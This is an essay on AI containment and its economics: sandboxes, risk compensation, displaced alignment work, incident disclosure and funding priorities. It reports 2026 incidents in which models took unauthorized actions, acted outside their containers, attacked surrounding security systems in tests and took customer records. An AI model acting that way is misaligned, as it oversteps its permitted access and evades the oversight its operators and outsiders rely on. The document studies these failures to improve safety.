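In its engineering account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic argues that once a company can limit the damage a more capable agent could do, the agent's usefulness can justify deploying it. For example, a firm can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the possible damage was too great, but it expects similarly capable models to become suitable for wider release as defenders secure critical systems and safeguards improve.

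Containment can also replace supervision. Anthropic writes that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight", and it provides a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended.

Running more tasks can cancel out the gain from making each one safer. If a sandbox halves the chance that any one task goes badly wrong, but the firm then runs three times as many tasks, it should expect 50% more failures than before.

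How much protection a firm loses by relaxing oversight depends on how good the oversight was. Anthropic's users were approving almost every request, so a sandbox that replaces most of those approvals probably makes them safer. A firm loses more if a person was reading the agent's work carefully, especially when the harm would come from actions the agent is permitted to take. For example, a sandbox won't stop the retailer's agent from falsely accusing a customer of fraud in a public reply, but an attentive reviewer might.

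Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a related problem they call the "dangerous valley". A developer won't deploy a very unsafe AI system because it is too risky even for the developer, while a very safe system is good for everybody. In between, a system can be safe enough for the developer to profit from it but not safe enough for society to want it deployed. They point out that the problem can arise when a developer decides whether to begin or continue training. They write about alignment, but the same reasoning applies to containment.

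In the earlier example, a developer expects to gain $100 billion from a training run. A catastrophe would destroy the developer, which is worth $1 trillion, and cost the world $100 trillion. A developer that considers only its own money will go ahead if the chance of catastrophe is below about 9%. At 12%, it won't train the model, so the run endangers nobody. If new barriers would cut the chance to 5%, the developer will start the run, and the world will face a 5% chance of catastrophe from it instead of none. Unless other people also benefited from the model, the barriers would have to cut the chance to about 0.1% before the run was worth its risk to the world.

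Better containment was a condition for resuming work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it helped training go ahead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic intended some of its pauses to give it time to harden its sandboxes and set up live monitoring.

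The effect on risk depends on what the companies would have done without the new barriers. If OpenAI would have waited for much stronger evidence that its models were aligned, the barriers raised the risk by ending a useful delay. If it would have restarted training within weeks anyway, they lowered the risk by making that run safer. The second case seems more likely, because OpenAI had trained its models behind weaker barriers until the summer and competition gave it strong reasons not to wait.

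Containment can also restrict what a firm can do with its models. OpenAI intends to keep its frontier training offline until it has adequate safeguards against unapproved actions online, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A model that can't browse during training may learn some tasks less well, a drawback OpenAI is accepting.

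Research on other safety measures suggests that people often offset part of the benefit by taking more risks. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) summarises several examples, including the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers became more aggressive after seat-belt laws, which partly offset the protection from the belts. Other researchers linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past technological disasters to AI, makes the same point about operators who use safety technology to take more risks. These comparisons make a positive *w* plausible, but they don't show how large it is for AI agents. A driver also bears much of the risk of driving faster, whereas a developer that trains a riskier model imposes nearly all of the danger on other people.

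A long period without escapes could also encourage risk-taking. Guest and colleagues warn that safety techniques that work on current models may convince people that AI is generally safe, even though the techniques may fail on more capable models. A sandbox that has held for a year could mislead a developer, or a government considering regulation, in the same way.

### What containment displaces

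The best direct evidence on what work containment displaces comes from Anthropic's reorganisation in the spring. The company reassigned 150 product engineers and moved some researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Most of the displaced work that Anthropic describes would have improved its products or made its models more capable, so losing it was probably neutral for catastrophic risk, or even helpful.

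But Anthropic also says the security effort took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary. It doesn't say how much of that research was about alignment, and the public record doesn't show whether security projects delayed any important alignment experiments.

OpenAI said its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first, which suggests that it tried to protect that work from the delays, but some of the work may still have stopped during the move. According to Business Standard, OpenAI also used a vast amount of computing power to attack its own barriers. Alignment researchers could have used some of that computing power.

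In the same August post, OpenAI said it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training and investing aggressively in alignment research, so it didn't present containment as a replacement for alignment. The incidents gave it reasons to do more of both, and the two budgets may have grown together. That would make *d* small, but not zero if OpenAI would have spent even more on alignment without having to pay for new sandboxes.

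In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They counted 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities, and used an AI model to help sort them by subject. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. About 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities'. Only four papers in the whole collection addressed the moderation and filtering of deployed systems.

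These figures show no sign that containment was crowding out alignment before spring 2025. Companies were publishing a lot about alignment and very little about safeguards around models in use. Delaney and colleagues' smaller study found no papers in the category closest to containment, which is consistent with this.

But the study can't show whether containment displaces alignment work. It counts papers, not money, staff or computing power, and a company can spend millions on a sandbox without publishing anything. The data also end more than a year before the incidents that made companies rebuild their barriers. Even if alignment papers fell after security spending rose, that wouldn't prove displacement, because companies may be publishing less of their research. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a drop in published research between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind,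 and mention reports that competition may explain it.

Internal budgets would be better evidence. A company could publish the hours and computing power it gives to containment, alignment and capabilities each quarter, along with the projects it postponed to do security work. Until one does, any value for *d* is a guess, though 4% is probably too high for the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

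### Tools and reports that others can use

Anthropic has published the code of the sandbox it built for Claude Code, so anyone can check how the boundary works and other firms can build on it. A small company that can't afford a security team can start from a design that a large one has already tested, which takes nothing away from Anthropic. Publishing the code may also give more firms an incentive to use agents more freely, because any firm that adopts the sandbox can let its agents run with fewer interruptions. The release can therefore raise both *k* and *w*.

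Incident reports have had clearer benefits. Anthropic began reviewing its own test records two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers to his questions suggested that its own systems would ever have caught its three incidents. If he is right, the organisations that Claude broke into learned of the break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

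OpenAI's disclosures also helped alignment research. Anthropic drew on them to build simulated tests for the model it had deliberately trained in flawed environments. OpenAI used the hardest exercises from the Hugging Face incident to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models in a simulation, so they are limited evidence that Astra is safe. But researchers now have a test for a kind of misbehaviour that earlier tests missed.

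After its own incidents, Anthropic similarly added pre-release tests, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The model should give up rather than recklessly look for a target outside the exercise.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a third example, in which a model that the company was using internally on long tasks failed in ways its tests had not anticipated. OpenAI suspended access, used the failures to design new tests and improve the model's alignment, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. Containment gave OpenAI a place to find these problems and time to study them. The lessons also helped make the model acceptable for use again, so this case too involves both *k* and *w*.

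OpenAI found flaws in other companies' software by attacking its own barriers. It had kept a few services connected to its training environment for functions such as logging and authentication, and its agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the vendors. According to The Straits Times, the maintainers of Brotli, a compression program, had fixed the underlying bug in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they hadn't released the corrected version.

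Companies still withhold much of the information outsiders would need. Casar complained that Anthropic hadn't released the logs of its incidents or said how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. Publishing such information exposes a company to lawsuits and bad publicity, while much of the benefit goes to competitors and strangers. Some details could also help attackers. Guest and colleagues suggest that when findings could speed up dangerous work, researchers consider sharing them only with people building safeguards, but acknowledge that secrecy makes findings harder to check.

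### Why firms supply too little shared safety

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it's hard to stop anyone from benefiting. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this idea to AI safety in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They argue that markets may provide too little safety because a company pays the full cost of a safety measure but gets only part of the benefit. Each company or country may also hope to benefit from the others' efforts without paying for its own.

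If a sandbox around OpenAI's cluster prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including people who paid nothing. The sandbox itself isn't a public good, because OpenAI decides who can use it. Published sandbox code and detailed incident reports come closer to being public goods. If developers shared such reports only among themselves, economists would call the reports a club good, because members could use them freely but outsiders such as RubyGems and the retailer couldn't.

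One party sometimes gains enough from a public good to supply it alone. Blomquist and colleagues discuss this possibility for powerful states, and it partly applies to a large developer with valuable weights to protect. OpenAI had good reasons of its own to build stronger sandboxes. It had much less reason to help the price site's operator trace a misbehaving agent, because the agent would usually belong to another company and OpenAI would gain almost nothing.

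### What a funder should pay for

A foundation or government could reasonably leave containment spending to the firms, which have far more money than most donors. OpenAI and Anthropic both began strengthening their containment within weeks of discovering the incidents of 2026. Guest and colleagues warn that public money for alignment can replace work that companies would have done anyway, and the same could happen with containment.

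Suppose a foundation gives a developer $1 million for a better sandbox, and the developer had already planned to spend $900,000 on it. The grant buys only $100,000 of extra containment and frees $900,000 for other uses, which may include a larger training run. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a theoretical study of subsidies for computing power, finds that such help can backfire. In its model, subsidising a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals do often makes everyone safer, but subsidising one that cares only somewhat more can often do harm.

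*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that safety research should improve safety beyond what would have happened by default, and that researchers should report any increase in capabilities along with the safety gain, to show that total risk has fallen. A grant for a developer's ordinary sandbox would probably fail the first requirement.

The other view is that a funder should pay for the kinds of containment that firms buy too little of. These include measures that protect outsiders, which earn a firm little, and barriers around training, where the developer considers only a small part of the harm a catastrophe would do to the world. Firms' willingness to buy some containment doesn't mean they buy enough of these kinds.

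This argument is persuasive about what is missing, but it doesn't show that a grant is the right way to supply it. A rich developer with weak training barriers has enough money to strengthen them but too little incentive. A legal requirement, liability or an outside assessor with real power would address that problem better than a grant. It also matters whom government rules cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer and the specialists who adapt its AI for particular uses. In the model, weak rules that apply only to the specialists can reduce safety, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance. If that holds in practice, making the retailer buy a sandbox while requiring nothing of the developer could leave people worse off.

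Grants make more sense for work that no single firm has a reason to finance. Anthropic calls for collective investment in shared benchmarks, rules for disclosing incidents, common ways to identify agents, and tests in which companies attack one another's defences. A common identification system would let the operator of the price site find out whose agent was sending millions of queries. Outside experts could check whether developers have fixed the flaws they report, which METR and Redwood had not yet been able to do at OpenAI. A free, well-tested sandbox for independent researchers might prevent accidents like the one at WorkOS, where an individual's agent took a company's customer records.

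Detecting loss of control is another good candidate for funding. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the companies locked down their systems quickly after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with the models. Detection methods could help any developer that adopted them, and outsiders could use them to check a company's claims.

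A donor also has to consider what else the grant could have paid for. Even if containment displaces no alignment work inside a company, a foundation with a fixed budget has less money for alignment whenever it funds a sandbox. A donor who knows of a neglected alignment project that would cut catastrophic risk more than containment would do better to fund that project instead. A donor who mainly wants to protect outsiders from everyday harm has a stronger case for funding shared ways to identify agents and better incident reporting, even if these barely change the risk of catastrophe.
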